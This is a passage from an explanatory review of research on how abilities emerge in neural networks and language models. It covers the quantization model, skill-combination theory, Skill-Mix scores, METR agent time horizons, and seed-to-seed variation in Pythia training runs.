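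The probes show that the trained network's activity contains information about the pieces, but not when the network learned each one. They also don't show whether the network uses the pieces, which Brill and Carlson say only interventions could settle. Their data contain no tokens and no objects made of parts, so the result does not yet apply to text.

### Many jumps in one smooth average

Brill's separate clusters resemble the units in an earlier theory. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns discrete abilities, which they call quanta. Gokhale (2023), in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks*, summarises their theory as three hypotheses:

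- Networks reduce their loss by learning discrete computations.
- They learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which the data call for each one falls as a power law in its rank.

Together these explain how sudden gains can add up to a smooth scaling law. Suppose every test question needs exactly one quantum, and the share of questions that need quantum *k* is proportional to 1/k², the same rule that Brill's cluster sizes follow. The loss on a question is 1 before the network learns its quantum and 0 afterwards. The table shows the average loss as a percentage of its starting value.

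| Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on questions that need quantum 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 100% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 49 | 1.23% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.20% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

When the network learns quantum 50, it goes from failing every question of that kind to answering them all, but the average loss falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Beyond the first few quanta, each tenfold increase in the number learned cuts the average loss to about a tenth, which gives a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The average alone would give no sign of a sudden change.

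Michaud and colleagues first checked the idea on an artificial task made of many independent puzzles, where the loss on each example fell sharply at a particular number of parameters or amount of data. They then looked at single tokens in natural text. For most tokens, the loss improved at several different model sizes, and they call these tokens polygenic, a term borrowed from genetics. For some tokens, the loss fell in one step, and they call these monogenic because one quantum determines the result.

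This classification assumes the theory, so it cannot be used as evidence for it. A token whose loss falls gradually could depend on many quanta, each learned suddenly, or on one rule that the network learns slowly, as in Brill's version. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the first two hypotheses, and that confirming them would require studying the inside of the network. The power law is not conclusive evidence either, because Gokhale derives a power law without assuming one, from the time a network takes to get past obstacles of varying difficulty during training.

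Polygenic tokens also differ from the combined tasks in the image experiments. On a polygenic token, each quantum reduces the loss a little, so progress is gradual. A small blue triangle requires the right shape, colour and size together, so most of the gain comes when the model learns the last of the three. The average can be smooth in either case.

### Scores of released models

The same contrast can appear in the benchmark scores of successive models. An index that averages many benchmarks could rise steadily while the score on one of them climbs from near zero to a high level within a few months.

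If success on that benchmark depended on a few abilities that newer models had just acquired, the quantization model would predict this pattern, and so would Brill's theory for data with separate clusters. The product rule would also predict it if the test needs several skills at once. The record therefore does not favour any of these explanations.

It is also not a learning curve, because each score comes from a different finished model. The models differ in training data, size, design and training methods, and the developers keep many of these details secret. The horizontal axis is the calendar date, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the theories. Developers could also have prepared later models for this kind of task once the test was public. We can't tell from scores several months apart whether the ability appeared suddenly within any one training run.

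The comparison can also be selective, because a benchmark whose scores rise fast attracts more attention than one whose scores rise slowly. A fair test would be to choose the benchmarks in advance and count how many had scores that jumped.

### What a forecaster would have to measure

To predict an onset from percolation theory, a forecaster would first have to choose the nodes. In the artificial language, they were single words with one meaning each. In English, "bank" has several meanings, and "the bank" and "it" can refer to the same thing. The nodes also have to suit the capability being predicted. A graph of entities and properties might help to predict when a model will recognise that lawyers can be stoic, but it is hard to see how it would help with arithmetic.

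The forecaster would then have to count the possible links of each node, including the most common nodes, which largely determine the threshold. Sampling could easily miss them. In the uneven graph from earlier in this section, a random sample of 50 nodes has a 61% chance of containing no common node. A forecaster with such a sample would conclude that every node has 10 possible links and put the threshold at 11%, about 900 times too high.

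Even a complete count would not be enough if the links are not random. The formulas apply to networks that *Scaling and universality for percolation in random networks* (2024) calls "uncorrelated" and "locally treelike", meaning that a node's number of links does not depend on that of its neighbours and that short loops are rare. Text probably breaks both conditions, because a document about a court case will mention the same people, places and actions together many times. The forecaster would have to measure these patterns and how often properties such as "tall" link different classes.

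Converting a number of links into an amount of training also requires measuring how quickly new pairs appear as a model trains on more text, and how many times a pair must appear in training before a particular network can use it. In the artificial language, the second number changed the predicted onset by thousands of iterations.

Brill's theory would require different measurements, mainly the share of neighbouring inputs that follow the same rule. Researchers don't yet have a way to measure this share, and Brill says more work is needed to define how it relates to a real task. They could instead look for its consequences, such as the sizes and dimensions of clusters. But in the project Brill mentored, different methods of estimating the dimension disagreed even on artificial data whose true dimension was known.

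Finally, the forecaster would need scores on individual tasks from many checkpoints of a single training run, and would have to publish the prediction before looking at those scores. Lubana and colleagues suggest starting with the public checkpoints of the Pythia models, and with capabilities that require learning facts and combining them in new ways.

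## Combining skills in language models

Forecasting an onset from percolation theory would require measurements of text that nobody has made. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) need far fewer measurements because they start from the scaling law. They ask what a lower prediction loss implies about a model's skills and its ability to combine them.

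### From loss to skills

For the Chinchilla models, the scaling law is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because several different words could reasonably come next. The rest is the excess loss. It falls by about half when *N* and *D* both grow tenfold, which takes about 100 times the training compute.

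Arora and Goyal use a well-known test sentence to connect excess loss to misunderstanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence, all of it excess.

Apart from the scaling law, the theory rests on two assumptions:

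- Understanding a piece of text takes *k* skills, which are a random draw from a long list.
- Multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and a model's average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss.

A model's competence on a skill is roughly how often it answers correctly on texts that require that skill. A mistake counts against every skill the text requires, so this measure tends to understate what the model can do.

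Arora and Goyal count a text as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. With an average loss of 0.05 per text, at most 10% of texts can fail. But these failures might all involve a few skills, or texts that combine skills in a particular way, and nobody knows how training distributes them.

The random mixing of skills limits how far failures can concentrate. Suppose each text needs eight skills, which form 28 pairs, and the model always fails on a random 10% of all pairs. About 95% of texts would contain at least one bad pair. Even if every bad pair included at least one skill from the same 5% of skills, about a third of texts would fail. A model that fails on only 10% of texts therefore cannot have that many bad pairs.

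The theorem makes this exact for single skills. If a share θ of texts fail, then at least 1 − α of the skills have at most βθ of their texts among the failures, provided that

D(βα‖α) > H(θ)/(kθ)

This is a rearranged form of the paper's condition. Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), and D(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). H(θ) measures how many sets of texts could be the failed ones, and kθD measures how unlikely it is that randomly assigned skills would pile up in a given one of those sets. When kθD is larger than H(θ), there is almost certainly no set in which the skills pile up this way.

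With *k* = 8, θ = 10% and α = 20%, β is about 3.1. So for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on at most 31% of the texts that use the skill.

### From single skills to combinations

Suppose that scaling halves the loss, so at most 5% of texts fail. Arora and Goyal join the texts into random bundles of two and count a bundle as failed if either text fails, so at most 10% of bundles fail. Each bundle needs 16 random skills, or eight random pairs of skills. The numbers are the same as before, with bundles in place of texts and pairs in place of skills, so the theorem again guarantees that at least 80% of pairs have failures on no more than 31% of the bundles that need them.

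The next halving of the loss allows bundles of four. The table continues the example.

| Growth in both parameters and data | Texts that fail, at most | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Single skills |
| 10 times | 5% | Pairs |
| 100 times | 2.5% | Sets of four |
| 1,000 times | 1.25% | Sets of eight |

With 10,000 skills there are more than 10²⁷ sets of eight. A model trained on ten trillion tokens cannot have seen most of them, so it would have to generalise to be competent on most sets.

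The theory predicts a gradual rise in the number of skills a model can combine. This number doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, and no scale is special. Arora and Goyal say that "slow emergence" would be a more accurate term for what happens on most tasks.

The guarantee is a lower bound, so models could improve faster. It covers only texts like those in the training data, and a model can satisfy it without ever learning some skills and combinations. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that skills mix at random, which is doubtful for real text. If legal documents keep combining the same few skills, a model can reach a low loss on them without being able to combine those skills with others.

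### The same kind of graph without a threshold

Arora and Goyal represent their assumption as a bipartite graph, with skills on one side, texts on the other, and links showing which skills each text requires. It resembles the graph of entities and properties that Lubana and colleagues used, but its links stay the same as the model improves, rather than building up during training until they form a large cluster. The proof requires only that the links be random, much as a poll requires a random sample, and does not depend on whether the graph is connected.

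Other researchers have since added a connection threshold to this account. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) links two learned skills if they appear in the same text and calculates when the learned skills form a giant component. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model first learns concepts from texts and then acquires skills, some of which have other skills as prerequisites. These theories can produce thresholds because they add assumptions about how skills depend on one another.

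### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it probably appeared in the model's training data. A program picks *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. For three skills, the text can be at most two sentences long. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model gets a chance to improve its first answer.

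Another language model grades the text out of *k* + 3 points, with one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. With GPT-4 as the grader, Yu and colleagues used 100 combinations of skills and topic for each *k*. The model being tested wrote three texts per combination, and the grader marked each text three times. The table shows how often the best of the three texts earned full marks.

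| Model (2023) | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

In a stricter version of the test, Yu and colleagues dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no point for a skill the text named. GPT-4 still scored 95% with two skills, but only 8% with six. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never occurred together in its training data.

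These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show the limits of current models. Grading was also imprecise. LLaMA-2-70B gave higher scores than GPT-4 and was biased toward models from its own family, and five human graders disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average.

The results offer only loose support for the theory. Larger LLaMA-2 models did better at combining two skills, but with three skills, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 2%, below the 13-billion-parameter model's 5%. In addition, the theory concerns understanding texts, while Skill-Mix tests writing them.

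### Does the product rule hold?

Under the product rule from the image experiments, a model's score on two or three skills together would be its single-skill score squared or cubed. Yu and colleagues did not test single skills, but Zhao, Kaur and colleagues did in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024). They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on GPT-4 texts that had earned full marks. The predictions below apply the product rule to their single-skill scores.

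| Fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills: measured | 2 skills: predicted | 3 skills: measured | 3 skills: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | 21% | 2% | 10% |
| Texts with one skill | 88% | 27% | 77% | 5% | 68% |
| Texts with one to three skills | 96% | 65% | 92% | 33% | 88% |

The rule works for pairs before fine-tuning and fails almost everywhere else. Fine-tuning on single skills raised the single-skill score from 46% to 88%, but the score on pairs barely changed. If pairs required only the two separate skills, their score should have nearly quadrupled. Keeping the best of three attempts, as Yu and colleagues did, would distort the comparison, but even after allowing for that, the rule predicts about 59% for pairs in the second row.

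The rule fails because a skill becomes harder to show when the text must also show others. After single-skill training, the average share of requested skills that earned a point fell from 88% for one skill to 62% for two and 50% for three. The length limit probably explains part of this drop, since texts with one or two skills are both limited to one sentence. Multiplying the rate measured within the combined task instead gives a much closer result. The model trained on up to three skills showed 73% of the requested skills in three-skill texts, and 0.73 cubed is 39%, compared with a measured 33%.

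Language models seem able to learn how to combine skills in general. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on texts that combined literary and rhetorical skills, and on skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge, one at a time. They then tested it on combinations of skills from those other categories. When the test required three of these skills, the share of answers with full marks rose from 4% to 37%. The model also improved at combining four and five skills, although no training text had more than three.

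Newer experiments give mixed results on whether separately learned skills combine without such practice. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught Llama3.2-3B two logical skills by training a new vocabulary token for each. When given both tokens, the model produced texts with both skills at a high rate, as graded by GPT-5, but this result covers only one pair of skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested 27 ordered pairs of separately trained operations on four small models. When a model had to apply both operations in one call, average accuracy was between 1.1% and 6.8%, although one pair reached 69% on the smallest model.

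Larger models also fail on combinations whose parts they can handle. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models got a question wrong when they could answer each of its steps separately. This failure rate fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 to 405 billion parameters, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model from the same period that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Working through the steps one by one may explain much of that difference.

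### A constant risk of failure on long tasks

Long tasks also test the product rule, with successive steps in place of skills. The research organisation METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

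Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, whatever happened before. Its probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

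Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fits the assumption of constant risk much less well. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, from The Decoder, reports METR's figures of 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. In a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributes the gap to a flatter success curve and warns that the suite had too few long tasks to set an upper limit on the 50% figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has since increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

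By 2026 Ord had changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. If the risk does fall this way, agents do better than a constant risk implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The risk might only appear to fall. Ord noted in a footnote in 2025 that some tasks are harder for an agent than others that take a human equally long. Suppose that the risk is constant within every task, but that 40% of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and 60% have one of 18 hours. These half-lives are invented to match Claude Opus 4.5's average success rates of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes. Nearly all long tasks in the hard group fail, so beyond the first few hours the average success rate depends almost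 entirely on the easy group and declines slowly.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity is general. For the type of curve METR fits, a mixture of constant risks can explain any ratio of 0.25 or less, and so can a mixture of risks that rise within each task. The curve alone, however precisely measured, therefore cannot show that the risk falls.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on or only varies between tasks. If each task has a constant risk and the runs are independent, two runs both succeed as often as one run on a task twice as long, because squaring 2^(−t/h) gives 2^(−2t/h). This holds for every task, so it also holds on average, however much the tasks vary. If the risk fell within tasks, two runs would both succeed only as often as one run on a task more than twice as long.

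Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the original release, comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising risk for the five most capable models. In the revised suite, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. The test assumes that difficulty is spread the same way among short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans, the risk would appear to rise even if it did not. Varied difficulty is therefore enough to explain the 0.09, but the data do not show how the risk changes within a task.

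### Learning skills and completing steps

The formula by Okawa and colleagues and Ord's half-life both multiply probabilities, but the first describes how a network acquires concepts during training, and the second describes how a trained agent performs on long tasks. In the image experiment, a network that hasn't yet learned a required concept fails every attempt. On a long task, an agent that can do every step may still make a mistake on one, so it can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

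Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that many failures come from something lasting about the model and the task, such as a missing skill, rather than from bad luck. Runs could also agree because of shared technical faults, or because a model gives nearly the same output each time.

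Even when models risk failing at every step of a task, success can appear suddenly as they improve. The table gives the success rate on eight-hour tasks for models with increasingly long 50% horizons. One column assumes a constant risk of failure that is the same for every task. The other uses the type of curve METR fits, with a slope chosen to match the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

| 50% horizon | Same constant risk on every task | Flatter curve |
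|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 23% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 60% |

When tasks are equally hard, success stays near zero and then climbs quickly, even though the horizon only doubles from one row to the next. The flatter curve has no sudden rise. If it is flatter because the tasks vary in difficulty, success on an individual task could still rise abruptly while the average over all eight-hour tasks improves slowly.

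## When capabilities appear in real training runs

Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, lets researchers follow realistic training runs and compare several runs of the same size. Each run has 154 public checkpoints over 143,000 training steps, with about 2.1 million tokens of text per step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

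### Four tasks and ten runs per size

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested these runs on four tasks, mainly with a single prompt for each:

- Copying: the prompt gives a string of numbers and repeats it without the last one, which the model has to supply.
- In-context repetition: a word from earlier in the text breaks off after "atten", and the model has to add "tion".
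- Pattern completion: the model continues a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to name Mary.

A model counted as having the ability once it gave the correct token a higher probability than any other. On the copying task, some smaller models learned the answer, while others of the same size never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Successful runs learned it at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. Even small models learned repetition early, but most runs near the size of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) never learned to name Mary.

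*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that in one 410-million-parameter model the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose abruptly to about 0.6. Probability is continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the jump. However, a plot of probability can hide early progress, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred looks flat. A plot of the loss on the correct number would show that rise.

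The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also limits how precisely a rise can be timed. After the first 1,000 steps, they are 1,000 steps apart, which is 0.7% of the run but about 2.1 billion tokens, far more text than the artificial-language network of Lubana and colleagues saw in its entire training. A rise that looks abrupt because it falls between two checkpoints could therefore look gradual if it were measured as often as in a toy experiment.

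### Single prompts and whole benchmarks

Baherwani and colleagues found that a model began to solve different prompts for the same task at different times within a training run, so the onset on one prompt only approximates the onset of the ability. All ten of the largest models solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying prompt in a follow-up check.

van der Wal and colleagues looked at the same runs and came to a calmer conclusion, that training is largely stable. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, apart from two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss spiked during training. The individual answers agreed much less. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5. Ten runs can thus have nearly the same average while each gets different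 questions right, which fits the scatter on single prompts.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the initial parameters, but each run also had its own order of training text, so either could be responsible.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also studied Pythia but reached a different conclusion about the effect of size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they followed models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks and found that most sizes learned them after similar amounts of text. Beyond some size, extra parameters did not make learning faster. On the task with John and Mary, models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

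The two findings overlap only partly, because Baherwani and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, roughly where the speed-up ended on this task. They also used a stricter test. Tigges and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred "Mary" to "John", averaged over 70 sentences. A model can prefer the right name and still fail the stricter test by giving "the" a higher probability than either name.

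### What changes in the model's attention

For each token, every attention head in a transformer weights all earlier tokens, and these weights form the head's attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the sudden gains came from new attention patterns.

To test this, they took the first checkpoint that solved a prompt and the checkpoint just before it. They recorded a head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, without changing any parameters. They tried this for each head separately, then imposed together the 16 patterns that most raised the probability of the correct answer. This closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints.

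Many of the attention patterns make sense. In the copying task, two heads at first spread their attention almost evenly. One then came to attend to the previous token, and the other to the number the model had to copy. In the task with John and Mary, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

This is good evidence that the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention was in the right place, but weaker evidence that only attention had changed. The later model used all of its parameters up to that layer to compute the pattern, and in a copying task, a pattern that points at the right number nearly gives the answer. The method resembles Park and colleagues' experiment, which moved an embedding module from late in training into earlier checkpoints, and shares the weakness that the help comes from a model with more training.

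The mechanism also varies between prompts. In the seven largest models that solved every copying prompt, pairs of prompts shared an average of six of their 16 most important heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues call this a high degree of overlap, but most of the important heads still differed from prompt to prompt.

### Longer contexts and larger searches

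Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks where they knew it. In one, a small transformer reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

The network's loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped in steps, and each step came from learning one output bit. In the step the researchers examined closely, two attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and focused on the three relevant bits. The order and timing of the steps changed with the seed. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits, the flat stretches disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once, so computing the answer was easy once the network attended to the right bits.

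They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them each output needed. With 8 inputs, the network could learn every version. With 16, it struggled when each output needed about half of them. With 32, it had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, except when each output needed one input or all 32.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* explains this as a search through possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The count can't be the whole explanation, because the network seems to have succeeded with three inputs out of 16 but failed with two out of 32, which can be chosen in only 496 ways.

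The other task is a cellular automaton, in which the colour of each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This pattern is simple, but wider rows mean the network has to find it in a longer sequence. The loss curve was smooth for narrow rows and abrupt for wide ones. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. The bonus for correct attention cut the initial flat stretch to about 100 steps at every width, so longer sequences delayed learning mainly by making the pattern harder to find.

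These experiments suggest why larger language models might learn earlier. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues propose that each head gives the network another chance to find the right pattern. But larger Pythia models generally have more layers as well as more heads, and on the task with bits, networks with 8 or 12 layers failed while a single-layer network succeeded. Nobody has varied the number of heads alone in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues also found that the largest Pythia models learned no faster than the 410-million-parameter one, despite having many more heads.

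*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also supports the general idea. It starts from the hypothesis that learning to attend to a few tokens among many is especially likely to produce sharp transitions. Using theory and small experiments, it found that the timing of these transitions follows power laws that depend on the task, the network's design and the training method, and that repetition in the data can make them start much earlier.

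### How a mixture of runs can look like a threshold

Plots of ability against model size usually show one run per size, which can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy.

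An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could appear between any two neighbouring sizes. Most of the other possible plots rise and fall again at least once. The only thing special about the step from size 3 to size 4 is that the share of successes passes one half.

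When Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, the runs still formed two groups, so the jumps are not an artifact of scoring. They also found a real threshold in network size. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums, and high-scoring runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this threshold was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would probably place it too high.

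Their test on larger language models is less convincing. Training a model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell in the upper group. But the upper group starts at 25% accuracy, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions, and the lower group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a run learned the format. The runs of each model also started from the same pretrained weights, except in the two reset layers.

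The Pythia results suggest one way such mixtures arise. If runs learn an ability at different times and all stop at step 143,000, those that would have learned it later count as failures. A larger model that learns earlier on average will then have fewer failures, even if the ability doesn't require its size. Some failures have a different cause. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. Most six-layer networks scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored zero. Those networks had learned the wrong rule, and more training on the same data might never have corrected it.

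### Training loss as a predictor

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had already linked an abrupt gain to attention in BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. According to Baherwani and colleagues' summary, BERT learned abruptly when particular attention heads picked up the syntactic structure of sentences.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a case with even more regular timing. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, and all those with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The timing may vary so little because text offers constant opportunities for this kind of copying, whereas it rarely calls for copying a long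 string of numbers.

Onsets seem to depend partly on the training loss, but not on it alone, which makes them harder to predict. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues reported a loss threshold for exam scores, and Kendiukhov concludes that loss is a more fundamental predictor than the number of parameters. But *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* points out that Pythia runs of the same size reached similar losses and still differed in what they could do. In the experiments with Qwen2.5, the overall training loss formed one smooth cluster across 80 seeds, while the loss on exam questions formed several.

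These results are compatible if loss predicts average performance. A low loss may be necessary for an ability without guaranteeing it, and a benchmark with thousands of questions averages out chance differences between runs. A forecaster could use the loss to estimate when a benchmark score will start to rise, but not to predict which of ten similar models will be able to copy a string of numbers.

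### A claimed transition in a very small model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a sudden change in a network of 3.6 million parameters, with no sign of it in the loss curves. The network learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time from a text of about 1.1 million characters. Across five seeds, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspelled words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply.

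The main statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The study splits the generated text into 21-word windows, counts the correct and incorrect words in each, and divides the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for events that occur independently at random, as in a Poisson distribution. It fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. The study interprets this "flip" as a reorganisation of the network.

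The flip follows from the counting method. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts add up to 21. If each word is independently correct with probability *p*, the ratio is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. As *p* grows from 10% to 90%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, no matter how gradual the growth or how random the words. The two measures are also not independent confirmation of each other.

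Other details are unclear. The study places the transition at steps 230 to 250 but also says that the checkpoint at step 350 corresponds to it precisely. It says the text was generated by random sampling, but also by always choosing the most likely character. The rise in word length may still be a real and fairly sudden change. But it concerns spelling, and the study did not examine the network's internals, so the result adds little to the evidence about why abilities appear.

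### Consistent timing in images, scattered timing in text

Park and colleagues found that interventions could make their image model generate small blue circles from about the same training step with every seed. The onsets in Pythia are scattered, but the studies measured different things, so the results need not conflict.

Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model answered an ordinary prompt. The image models also varied on that measure, since some runs eventually drew the right picture and others never did. In the image study, the earliest point in training at which an intervention worked was consistent across runs. Nobody has measured the equivalent in Pythia, where Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns only into the checkpoint immediately before the onset.

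They could extend the experiment by moving the same patterns into earlier and earlier checkpoints of each run. If the patterns began to work at about the same step in all ten runs, while the ordinary onsets stayed scattered, Pythia would match the image models. If the step at which the patterns first worked varied with the ordinary onset, the image models' consistent timing would seem to be specific to simple pictures. Image models don't have to find a few relevant tokens in a long text, which may be enough to explain their steadier timing.

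### Attention patterns and percolation

Lubana and colleagues suggested a test of their percolation account on Pythia's checkpoints, but nobody appears to have published that test. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models, but their tasks, copying numbers and naming Mary, do not depend on having learned which properties go with which entities, so their results neither support nor refute the percolation account.

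Variation between seeds could help distinguish the explanations. Under percolation, the onset depends on how many different pairs the model has seen, which random shuffling hardly changes. In the artificial language, a class needs about 402 links, and chance would shift the time needed to collect them by only about 5%. Percolation therefore predicts nearly the same onset in every run, whereas a search for attention patterns could produce the large differences seen in Pythia. Percolation also doesn't explain why larger models learn earlier from the same text, unless they need to see each pair fewer times.

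Attention is clearly the better explanation for copying and similar tasks, because the ability appeared when the researchers changed the attention patterns. It explains the slow rise in the descriptor score less well, since that score began rising well before the network strongly increased its attention to the subject of the sentence.

Both mechanisms could limit the same ability. To infer that a lawyer can be stoic, a model needs enough connected facts about lawyers, and it has to attend to the word "lawyer" when it writes the sentence. The ability would then appear only once both requirements are met. Adding filler words between the subject and the descriptor in the artificial language could separate the two, because it would make the attention pattern harder to find without changing the number of entities, properties or links. If the turning point stayed where it was, attention would not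 be the bottleneck. If it moved later and began to vary between seeds, the curves that Lubana and colleagues fitted with percolation would depend partly on how easily a network can find the right word in a short sentence.

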